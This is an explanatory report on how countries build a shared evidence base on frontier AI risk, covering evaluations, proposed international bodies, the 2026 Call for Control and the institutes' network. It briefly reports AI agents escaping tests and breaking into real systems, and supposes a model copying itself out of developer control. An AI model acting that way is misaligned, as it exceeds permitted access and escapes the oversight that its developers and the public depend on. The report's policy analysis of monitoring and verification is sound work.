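# International scientific networks on AI safety: how countries could build a shared evidence base on frontier risk

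## What a shared evidence base is and why countries want one

Through international scientific networks on AI safety, governments, public research bodies and independent scientists compare what they know about the dangers of advanced AI systems. They aim to build a shared evidence base, meaning findings on AI capabilities, risks and safeguards that several countries can inspect, compare and rely on. The idea took its present form in November 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the most capable models. Since then, states have opened institutes to test such models, linked some of them together and commissioned a recurring international report on the science. A few companies and national bodies still hold most of the underlying knowledge.

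### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that qualifies this year may not qualify the next. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing text, producing images and programming, while a narrow system does one. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, uses a slightly wider definition that includes narrow systems with comparably dangerous capabilities.

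An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what a user can make it do. The UK government's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has described automated question sets, one of its techniques, as broad but shallow. For more depth, evaluators use red-teaming, in which people act as adversaries and search for weaknesses. The institute tested the cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, with capture-the-flag challenges (security exercises in which the model must find hidden information or get past defences) and simulated multi-step attacks. It found continued improvement on the challenges and significant improvement on the simulations.

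Such results depend heavily on elicitation, the prompts, tools and settings that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's best performance. An evaluator may give the model a command line, let it produce several answers and pick the best, or run it inside a scaffold, software that leads it through a task in stages. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research estimating that these techniques improve performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training. Two competent teams can therefore test the same model and report quite different abilities, and a low score may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough to bring out what the model can do.

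An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI or studies its safety, whatever its official name. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies that focus on evaluations and have no regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office does similar work but also enforces law.

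A scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts weigh existing research for policymakers without doing new experiments. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the current example, and it makes no policy recommendations.

### Four kinds of evidence

Countries can pool test results, incident records, syntheses of research and agreed research questions. Developers, institutes and independent evaluators produce test results for people deciding whether to release a model and for other evaluators who want to repeat the test. Companies, users and public authorities record incidents in which developing or deploying AI caused harm, and regulators and researchers use these records to learn what goes wrong outside the laboratory. Panels of scientists write syntheses for ministers, officials and negotiators who cannot read the underlying studies.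 Scientists, institutes and funders agree on research questions, which research groups use to choose what to study next.

These four materials need different handling. Another team can repeat a test if it has the model and a record of the set-up. An incident report's value to a foreign reader depends on a full description and common rules for counting, because nobody can rerun the incident. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, lists some unresolved questions, such as how much damage makes an event an incident and what it means for an AI system to have caused it. A synthesis has the weaknesses of the studies it draws on. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for some risks is now robust, while the case for others rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Research questions are the easiest of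 the four to share because they contain no findings, and Thurnherr says institutes should share research agendas and open questions by default.

### A few developers, many exposed countries

The United States produced 64.5% of the notable AI models that appeared in 2024 and China produced 24.2%, according to figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", and a model can qualify by, for example, costing more than a million dollars to train. Leading systems cost hundreds of millions, and the largest training runs will cost more than a billion by 2027 if costs keep growing at their recent rate of about 3.5 times a year. Few universities or governments can build such systems to check companies' claims about them.

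Outside scientists lack information as well as money. Developers keep private much of what they know about a model's training data, the safety problems that came up during development and the results of internal tests. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as protecting intellectual property or the model's security. Leading companies also run internal systems more capable than anything they sell, so an outside scientist who studies the public product may be studying an outdated model.

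Exposure to the risks is spread more widely. Companies deploy systems built in one country in many others, and people may be harmed in a country that had no part in building them. Because a small number of models underpin applications in health care, finance and education, one fault can cause failures in several sectors and countries at once. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, a Tech Policy Press article by a co-lead of a session at the Geneva meeting on AI governance, compares policymakers' position to regulating road safety without speed limits or crash tests. The comparison is an advocate's, and by 2026 rough equivalents of crash tests existed for AI. But a government without an institute or a developer of its own has to take the results largely on trust.

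### The case for pooling

Public testing capacity is scarce. According to Araujo and colleagues, the US institute had $10 million and around a dozen staff in late 2024. The UK institute, the best funded of the first wave, had about £100 million and dozens of researchers. Thurnherr argues that if these two share methods, early results and testing software, other institutes can start from that work and add to it. She cites Inspect, the UK institute's software framework for running evaluations, as a tool that would speed up work abroad.

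A second team can also check the first team's work. Bengio and colleagues report that what a red team finds can depend on its members, its instructions and the tools available to the model, and researchers have questioned whether red-teaming gives reproducible results. Failure to find a flaw is weak evidence that there is none. Evaluators with different habits, languages and specialisms have some chance of catching what the first team missed.

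Advocates of pooling tend to overlook that this benefit conflicts with the saving in effort. Thurnherr does raise the conflict, arguing that some duplication is useful in a young field and that institutes that share too much may all come to rely on one method and miss the same problems. The practical answer is probably to share tools and plans freely but still repeat the tests that large decisions depend on.

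A shared evidence base also helps diplomacy. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) starts from the premise that managing these risks requires coordination among actors with different interests, values and perceptions. IAPS, a think tank whose staff co-wrote the paper, points to climate change, where a common scientific picture was an important early step towards collective action. Negotiators who agree on how likely an event is can still disagree about how much risk to accept, but they can focus on that disagreement. Common methods would also spare companies conflicting national demands and give them less reason to relocate to the country with the weakest standards.

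The diplomatic argument has some indirect experimental support. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) draws on laboratory games about climate policy, in which players pay into a common pot to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When players are unsure where the threshold lies, contributions collapse, even among people who understand the stakes and prefer to cooperate. Better evidence might reduce that uncertainty for AI. But Mengesha explains the collapse by what each player expects the others to do, and proposes that companies and governments disclose in advance how they would respond to a warning. On this reading, shared facts are necessary but far from sufficient.

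### Reasons to hold back

The strongest objection to sharing evidence is that each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and evidence about dangerous capabilities can often help people cause harm. A detailed account of how testers drew a harmful capability out of a model also shows others how to do it. Even a bare result can lead a rival or a criminal to a line of work they had not thought promising. Thurnherr notes that research that makes a system safer also frequently makes it more reliable, and so more useful to a competitor. Only states with leading developers have a commercial and military advantage to lose by sharing.

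A second worry is that sharing evidence could make companies less willing to cooperate. First-wave institutes cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, so they depend on goodwill. If confidential material reaches a foreign government and then a competitor, the developer can stop cooperating, and the institute then has less evidence to share.

States also have reasons to hold back that are unrelated to secrecy. Bengio and colleagues point out that international coordination constrains national sovereignty and reduces room for regulatory experiments. Talks among countries with divergent priorities can drag on, and preparing material for others takes staff time. An institute that has circulated its research strategy may find it harder to change course. Mengesha describes preparation for AI failures as a public good that benefits everyone while the burden falls on those who must act, which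 leads to underinvestment and free-riding. Shared evidence is similar, because the country that paid for the tests and secured the access carries most of the risk of disclosure, while the others learn for free.

To manage these pressures, Thurnherr proposes sorting information by whether it is proprietary and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. Evaluation standards, incident definitions and lessons on how to run an institute raise neither concern, so she would share them by default. Test results shared after a model's release would need case-by-case judgement. She would withhold pre-release results, model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) and access to unreleased models from the wider group, though perhaps not from a trusted ally. The scheme is preliminary and based on reasoning rather than data. It also starts from the interests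 of Britain and the United States. Kenya or Indonesia might well want the pre-release results most, because they arrive while a release can still be stopped.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit of 1–2 November 2023. The countries included China, the United States, Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The participants described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature" and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of them, while leaving countries to develop "respective risk-based policies" that might differ with national circumstances and law.

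The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". They wanted it to complement existing cooperation, including in international forums, and to help supply "the best science available for policy making and the public good". The UK government's published text does not specify members, a budget or a secretariat for the network, nor does it limit the network to government bodies.

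Over the next six months, the UK, the US, Japan and Singapore set up institutes and the EU created its AI Office, according to the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. In April 2024, the EU and the US announced that the AI Office and the American institute would develop evaluation tools together.

On 21 May 2024, at a second summit, ten countries and the EU agreed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They acknowledged the need for a "reliable, interdisciplinary, and reproducible body of evidence". Reproducibility is the most demanding of these requirements, since it implies that someone else can obtain the same result. The statement includes all four kinds of evidence in some form: information about models and jointly made evaluations, the monitoring of harms and incidents, scientific assessments, and coordination to define priorities.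 The commitments are soft, since steps "may include" these things and governments will share information about models "as appropriate".

The statement closes with a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". This is narrower than the Bletchley wording because it drops the phrase "internationally inclusive", and eighteen of the Bletchley countries, including China, are not part of the statement. The network had also become mainly one of public institutes. The UK government announced that the agreement would bring together publicly backed institutions like its own. The Atlantic Council wrote that the statement "establishes" a network, but the text expresses only an ambition to develop one. The institutes held their inaugural meeting that November.

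The change created a group small enough, and similar enough in outlook, to start testing models together, but it left out the country with the second-largest share of notable models.

### The path of one finding

Suppose the question is whether a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. An institute or developer chooses test tasks, elicits the best performance it can from the model, and records the set-up along with the score. A second team repeats the test with its own prompts and graders. If the scores differ, the two teams look for the cause in the prompts, tools or grading before they conclude anything about the model. Experts then compare the finding with other research in a scientific assessment, which covers, among other things, how well success on written questions predicts success in a laboratory. This evidence can lead a company to delay a release, a regulator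 to ask for a safeguard, or a minister to fund better controls on the sale of dangerous materials.

In the closest real case, the steps happened in a different order. In 2025, several developers tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons, so they added safeguards and released them. Bengio and colleagues reviewed these decisions in February 2026 and still found it difficult to say how much the practical obstacles to building a weapon hold people back. Their summary does not mention a second team repeating the tests. Their report covers evidence published before December 2025, and they say the best systems improve significantly from month to month. A government that waits for a finding to pass through every stage may get a sound finding about a model that its developer has already replaced.

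## The designs proposed for an international scientific body

The governments that met at Bletchley did not settle what form their research network should take. Researchers had already started proposing designs, mostly modelled on institutions in other fields. One copies the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), another the physics laboratory CERN, and a third the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees nuclear safeguards. A fourth links the national institutes that governments have opened since 2023.

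*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) introduced much of the vocabulary used in the later debate. The paper describes four bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI, resembling the IPCC, would build expert agreement about risks and opportunities. In an AI Safety Project, resembling CERN, researchers would develop technical safeguards together. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards and do part of the IAEA's job. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire AI systems and distribute them to societies that lack them, so it would share technology rather than evidence. The paper doesn't include a network of institutes because it came out in July 2023, a few months before the first institute opened.

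### An assessment panel

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created the IPCC in 1988. It assesses published research and does none of its own. Hundreds of scientists, nominated by governments and observer organisations, do this work without pay. Government representatives then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Voluntary contributions from governments pay for a small secretariat, meetings and travel.

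An AI panel on this pattern would need access only to papers, not to models, so it would be cheap, and a country with no AI industry could join on the same terms as one with several leading developers. But the panel would know only what developers and outside researchers had chosen to publish, and in 2023 little research on the most advanced systems was available.

The best argument for the design is that a government finds it hard to disown a report after nominating its authors and approving its wording. The IPCC finished its first assessment in 1990, and negotiators drew on it for the UN climate convention, adopted in 1992. Ho and colleagues think an AI commission could also identify where international help with access to the technology would do most good, if it can keep its work from becoming politicised.

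Critics of using the IPCC as a model usually start with its slow pace. Its sixth assessment cycle ran from 2015 to 2023. Even the special report on 1.5 degrees of warming, which governments requested at the end of 2015, took until October 2018. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 four years later. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the computing power used to train GPT-4 at 10,000 times that used for GPT-2. A panel that started work when GPT-2 came out and took as long as the IPCC's sixth cycle would have finished in about 2026.

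In their 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Pouget and colleagues propose two separate assessments because they doubt that any single process can be quick, rigorous, inclusive and politically authoritative. The United Nations would run a broad assessment over several years, with deep involvement from member states. A separate body of independent scientists would report every year on the risks of advanced AI alone. They warn that putting both under one organisation could make the annual report slower, less focused and less independent.

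A similar division now exists. The International AI Safety Report came out in 2025 and 2026, and the UN General Assembly appointed the UN Panel's 40 experts in February 2026. But the split only partly solves the problem of pace, because a yearly report still lags behind models that companies replace every few months. The report also lacks the line-by-line approval that makes a climate summary awkward for a government to reject.

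### A joint laboratory

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 because none of them could afford the largest particle accelerators alone. Member states contribute in proportion to national income, and a permanent staff runs the machines for thousands of visiting scientists. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available.

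People who call for a "CERN for AI" may mean either of two different things. Under the Safety Project that Ho and colleagues describe, an international staff would study models that companies have already built. Governments would supply money and computing power, developers would supply the models, and the laboratory would produce safeguards and test methods. Its advocates expect pooled resources to speed up this work. They also concede that companies may refuse access to their best models, and that the arrangement may be inefficient because many safety researchers already work inside companies, next to the systems they study. A joint laboratory could duplicate their work or hire them away from it.

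Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies form a joint laboratory that would train frontier models itself. He calculates that, if the trends of 2024 continued, the largest training run of 2030 would need tens of millions of advanced chips, about five gigawatts of power and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Only the richest companies and states could pay for this, and he argues that an allied project would be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than one run by a technology giant or a single government. The partners would begin with a pilot, invest more as results came in, absorb the remaining projects and eventually reach agreements with adversaries. CERN's budget is only a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, so it is not a useful guide to financing a project of this size.

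Either laboratory could spread the capabilities it is meant to control. Visiting researchers would take home what they learned about building or breaking powerful models, and anyone who stole the weights would get the models' full capabilities at once. A duty to publish like CERN's, which works well for particle physics, would increase this risk.

Belfield's answer is to concentrate training at a few facilities with extensive security. This could well be safer than spreading it across several weakly guarded sites. In September 2024 he reported that no AI company had reached the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, at which defences would probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders.

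However, much of the protection comes from keeping people out. If a laboratory were confined to the United States and its allies and kept most of its work secret, other countries would have to rely on its own account of what it had built, much as they now rely on companies. A laboratory that only studied safety could be more open, publishing its methods while restricting access to the models.

### An inspectorate

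The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. States declare the material they hold. Inspectors then visit sites, take measurements, and install seals and cameras. The agency's board can report a breach to the UN Security Council. Member states pay assessed contributions, which are in effect compulsory dues, and some also give money voluntarily for technical assistance.

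Belfield gives his International AI Agency the same double mandate: to share research, access and benefits, and to monitor safeguards. National regulators would do the initial work. A company planning a very large training run would notify its government and submit a risk assessment, then let outside evaluators test the model before release. Belfield sets the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations, a figure that regulators in several jurisdictions were already using or considering. He would rather tie the rules directly to dangerous capabilities, but governments often learn what a system can do only after a developer has trained it.

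The agency would check that these national regimes worked. Its inspectors would collect usage reports from data centres and might visit them. In one technique Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, without seeing what they are computing. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. Evaluators would need structured access to the models, and perhaps to their weights. The agency would certify countries that regulate their developers properly. Under a companion Secure Chips Agreement, only certified countries could import the most advanced chips.

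The case for these designs rests on the physical infrastructure that AI needs. Frontier training depends on large, expensive, visible buildings, and Belfield expected inspectors to deal with only five to ten companies. The chip supply chain also has fewer suppliers than the nuclear one. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three.

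Counting chips is still an indirect way to look for danger. Belfield accepts that his plan would be much less useful if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, let developers reach the frontier without concentrating huge amounts of hardware. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem after the 1991 Gulf War, when they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared material. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement giving inspectors wider access. For AI, Belfield would give every advanced chip a unique identity, track its owners and audit a random sample. That might expose a large hidden cluster, but it would do less about a dangerous model trained on modest hardware.

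Mengesha points to a less famous part of the IAEA's work, its standard vocabulary for classifying incidents. This lets officials in different countries interpret an event quickly, without arguing over terms during a crisis. AI harms don't fit such categories well. A cyberattack may turn into a biosafety failure at a laboratory, or a model may copy part of itself out of its developer's control and leave everyone unsure how serious that is. Nuclear regulators also had decades to build trust and learn from mistakes, and Mengesha doubts that AI regulators will have that much time.

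### A network of national institutes

In the fourth design, each government pays for its own institute, whose staff test models that developers provide or that anyone can use. The institutes agree on methods, run the same tests and compare the results. This requires no new international organisation, or only a small one.

The nearest precedent is the science of measurement. Under a 1999 arrangement, national metrology institutes measure the same object or standard, publish how far their results differ and recognise one another's certificates, so no central laboratory has to do all the measuring. The Network, which links the AI institutes, moved towards this analogy in December 2025, when its members added the word "measurement" to its name. The analogy is limited because a reference weight stays much the same from one comparison to the next, while an AI model can disappear from the market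 within months and its score depends on how hard the tester tried.

The design is practical because it needs no treaty, a few countries can begin without waiting for the rest, and confidential material can stay with the institute that obtained it. Belfield regards the network as a step towards his inspectorate. Governments would first run evaluations, then develop the network, agree safeguards at the AI summits, start monitoring compliance, and finally try out inspections of data centres.

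But most of the network's members answer to ministers, which limits its independence. A government can cut an institute's budget or change its purpose, and the country that hosts the leading developers has the most say over what everyone else learns. Belfield replies that institutions, once built, create their own pressure to close loopholes, harmonise standards and stop free-riding. American policy soon gave reason to doubt this. His proposal built partly on a US executive order that required companies to report large training runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, four months after the date on Belfield's paper. The institutes have survived changes of government and name, which suggests that a modest technical body is harder to abolish than a reporting duty that companies dislike.

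### A framework centred on the United Nations

All four designs need a convener, and Chinese proposals differ sharply from American and British ones on who that should be. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues for a system centred on the United Nations. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Beijing's AI safety institute, led the programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the University of Southampton.

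They argue that no country can regulate away a risk that crosses its borders, yet countries differ in their level of development, their capacity to govern AI and what they worry about most. They want a framework that is authoritative, efficient and based on broad consensus. These aims conflict, because a body that waits for broad consensus tends to move only as fast as its most reluctant members. The UN can offer wide membership, including China and the many countries that have no institute and no prospect of one.

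The World Internet Conference report also criticises export controls and "technological blockades" as zero-sum thinking that leaves less room for cooperation. Belfield's agency depends on those controls, since access to chips is the reward for accepting inspection. If the Chinese government shared the report's view, it would see the Secure Chips Agreement as a more permanent blockade. China has meanwhile promoted its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. States founded it on 29 July 2026, according to *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times that presents it as part of a Chinese push for dominance in AI.

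### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Until September 2026, the inspectorate was discussed mainly by academics. That changed after a summer in which AI agents escaped from tests and broke into real computer systems, most notoriously those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. On 21 September, the day before leaders began gathering for the UN's annual debate, Finland's president Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

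The signatories state that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and make three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and qualified evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
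- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore a new international institution. It would be able to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

The Finnish president's website lists 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The European countries are Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain and Moldova. The others are Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, when the Dutch government released the text. The appeal remained open to other leaders.

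The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at the launch. Britain's absence was odd. Stanciuc reports that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. Trump had made the American position plainer two days before the launch, when he vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Chinese and American officials were by then discussing their own channel for AI concerns.

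News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, which would make it very different from a scientific network. Members of a network study what a model can do, and their findings oblige nobody to act. An institution that verifies compliance, as the IAEA does, needs rules to verify, access that a developer cannot refuse, and some consequence for a breach. The signatories settled none of this. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the text they signed is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

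An oversight body would still depend on the kind of work a network does. Before the body could convene states over a threshold, someone would have to measure whether a model had crossed it, using methods those states accepted. The request for shared incident reports and trusted evaluation in every region is close to what a network ordinarily does, and a government could support that request while opposing an inspectorate.

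The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, quickly supported the appeal. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave the usual reason for acting internationally, that safeguards must cross borders because the risks do, in a post quoted in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, was not persuaded. He says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate and that companies would carry on undisturbed in the meantime. He wants the European Union and the US government to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions.

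Spielkamp is right about the timetable. The IAEA was founded thirteen years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made its inspections obligatory for most states, came into force in 1970. Enforcement could also reach the developers sooner than the appeal can, since most of them are based in the United States and China, and neither country has agreed to inspections. But prosecutions in Brussels or Washington would do little for officials in Nairobi who need to know whether a model is safe to use in a hospital. A government can also enforce its own laws while it negotiates.

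Designs that require more access are generally politically harder for governments to accept, which helps explain why governments have so far set up assessment panels and a network of institutes but no joint laboratory or inspectorate for frontier AI.

| Design | Speed | Independence | Access required | Political cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment panel | Several years with line-by-line government approval; about a year when scientists lead | High for scientist-led reports, lower where governments approve the text | Published research only | Low |
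| Joint laboratory | Slow to set up, then continuous work | Moderate if it studies other developers' models; weak if it judges models it built | Deep access to company models, or enough chips to train its own | High: large budgets, and disputes over who may join and who may see the results |
| Inspectorate | Probably a decade or more to gain full powers; inspections could then be quick | High on paper, but dependent on the states that host developers | Data centres, chip records, models and perhaps weights | Very high: states accept foreign inspectors and limits on their developers |
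| Network of national institutes | Fast to start; a test can take weeks or months | Limited, since most institutes answer to their own governments | Public models, plus whatever developers agree to provide | Low to moderate: no treaty, but members must trust one another with sensitive findings |

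## The network of government AI institutes and its agreed methods

The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some take part through an AI safety institute and others through a government office with a similar job. They launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Since then they have tested models together and written guidance for other evaluators.

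### Membership, money and limits

The Network's members differ slightly from the governments that signed the Seoul Statement, which CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) calls the founding document. Germany and Italy signed the statement and looked likely to join, but in September 2024 the US government announced that Kenya would take the last place instead. Germany and Italy are still represented indirectly through the EU. China is still not a member. Neither is India, although the Network arranged to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026. Kenya is the only African member, and no Latin American country is a member.

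The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes named four areas of joint work in their mission statement (2024). They plan to research the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, develop common testing practices, look for shared ways to interpret test results, and help countries at every level of development take part. Members have no duty to carry out these plans, and each decides which of its results are suitable to share.

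The mission statement sets no common budget, so each government pays for its own staff and tests. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that governments and other funders put more than $11 million into research on AI-generated content at the launch, but this money did not create a common budget for the Network. The United States hosted the founding meeting, and Britain became Network Coordinator in December 2025. The coordinator helps shape the programme and leads the drafting of guidance, but has no stated authority over the other members.

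The Network also has no regulatory power and cannot compel access to a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that even the British institute depends on developers' goodwill. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until US authorities judged them secure. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that Washington reversed the policy in October and that the British institute kept its early access. Both governments belonged to the Network throughout, but membership did not prevent the US from interfering with Britain's tests.

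Pairs of members also make closer arrangements. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) covers information on frontier risks, coordinated evaluations and possible staff exchanges.

### What different members bring

Official figures for budgets and staff are incomplete, and those for smaller offices such as Kenya's are hard to find. In late 2024 the British institute had far more money than the American one. The institutes' mandates are easier to compare, and they differ a good deal.

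The UK's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the science ministry. Its staff study what advanced models can do, test safeguards and build software that other evaluators use. It contributes technical expertise and, when developers agree, experience with unreleased models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. As of March 2026, CAISI's focus areas include helping the US economy adopt AI, creating favourable conditions abroad for American AI, and tracking competition with China (NIST, 2026). Few other members could endorse these aims. But CAISI works closely with the American developers whose models the other members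 want to test, and can draw on NIST's long experience of measurement.

The EU's AI Office is a regulator, so definitions that are only good practice elsewhere can have legal weight in its work. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires them to show that their model evaluations have internal validity (the result comes from what the test was meant to measure and not from a fault in the set-up), external validity (the result also holds outside the test) and reproducibility. If the Network's members agree on what counts as a reproducible evaluation, their definition could eventually help determine whether a company has met its obligations. A regulator's presence may also make developers more careful about what they tell the other members.

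Kenya has no frontier developer and cannot match the UK institute's laboratory, but its officials know how people there use imported systems and can recognize wrong answers in Swahili. They can also tell better-funded members when a recommended procedure requires more staff or computing power than a new office has. If institutes in rich countries wrote the methods alone, they might not notice missed language errors or excessive resource requirements until other countries tried to use the methods.

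### The change of name

The members changed the Network's name and remit in early December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego held alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a renewed focus on the science of testing. The news service MLex highlighted the removal of "safety" in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

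By then the old name no longer described the two most influential members. Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name that February, and the Trump administration had renamed the American institute a few months later. The administration later dropped "safety" from the name of NIST's industry consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes that change as part of a continuing shift away from safety. Canada, Singapore and Australia still call theirs AI safety institutes.

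The change can be read as narrowing the Network's purpose. The founding statement was about risks and how to reduce them, while the British press release of December 2025 does not mention risk and mentions safety only in the old name. Before the launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) suggested in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that members seek consensus on safety frameworks, the rules by which companies decide how to handle dangerous capabilities. The consensus that members published after San Diego covers how to run and report tests, but not safety frameworks.

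A more favourable reading is that the new remit kept the United States in the network. When the consensus appeared in February 2026, NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". American officials can defend a group on those grounds much more easily if it improves measurement than if it exists to restrain AI. CAISI also hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST noted that the emerging consensus reflected CAISI's own work.

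Both readings fit the evidence. American companies build most of the leading models, so a Network without the United States would have had broader aims but much less to test. The drawback is that members now agree on how to measure a capability but not on how much of it should cause concern. Even so, seven months after the change, Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, wrote in Tech Policy Press that the Network was one of the most tangible policy innovations to come out of the AI summits.

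### What the members agreed in San Diego

In February 2026, the Network published eight points of consensus and five open questions in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they build or run it, state that purpose in the report, and describe their methods well enough for someone else to repeat the work, at least in principle.

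Evaluators should also fit the test conditions to the purpose. This means trying hard to elicit a model's best performance if that is what they want to measure, or copying everyday conditions if they are interested in everyday use. Every evaluation, even a cheap one, should include quality checks such as reading transcripts of the model's answers. Evaluators should report each evaluation separately, describe the elicitation they used, and explain the main findings in language a policymaker can follow.

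On validity, the members want estimates of uncertainty alongside scores and test conditions that resemble real use. They also agreed to take account of different languages and cultures, since a safeguard that works in one setting may fail in another. For many evaluators, this is the most demanding item on the list, because a test translated word for word may become easier or harder, or stop making sense, so someone who knows both languages has to check it.

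Few scientists would object to these principles. They are useful because an institute can cite them when a developer publishes an impressive number without explaining the method behind it.

The open questions are harder. Members and companies could not settle whether evaluations should always start from a risk model, meaning an account of how the thing measured could lead to real harm. Without one, a minister can learn that a model scored 80% and still have no idea whether that is dangerous. With one, ten governments must first agree on which harms to study, and that is partly a political choice. They also left open:

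- what evaluators should do first when money and time are short
- which details they should keep back
- how flexible a standard report template should be
- how to test a complete AI system, such as a bank's chatbot, as well as the model inside it

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes how several members then took up individual questions. The French institute recommends working out which decision a test will inform, and what result would change it, before spending any money. Evaluators can then begin with a light test and test further only if they find a signal. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for realistic test environments and for measuring how a system reached its result as well as the result itself. Canada's institute wrote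 about what evaluators should disclose.

### The American draft behind the guidance

In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul and completed its first full guidance document. Members based it largely on NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices that CAISI had released as a draft on 30 January. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as intended for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators can compare several models.

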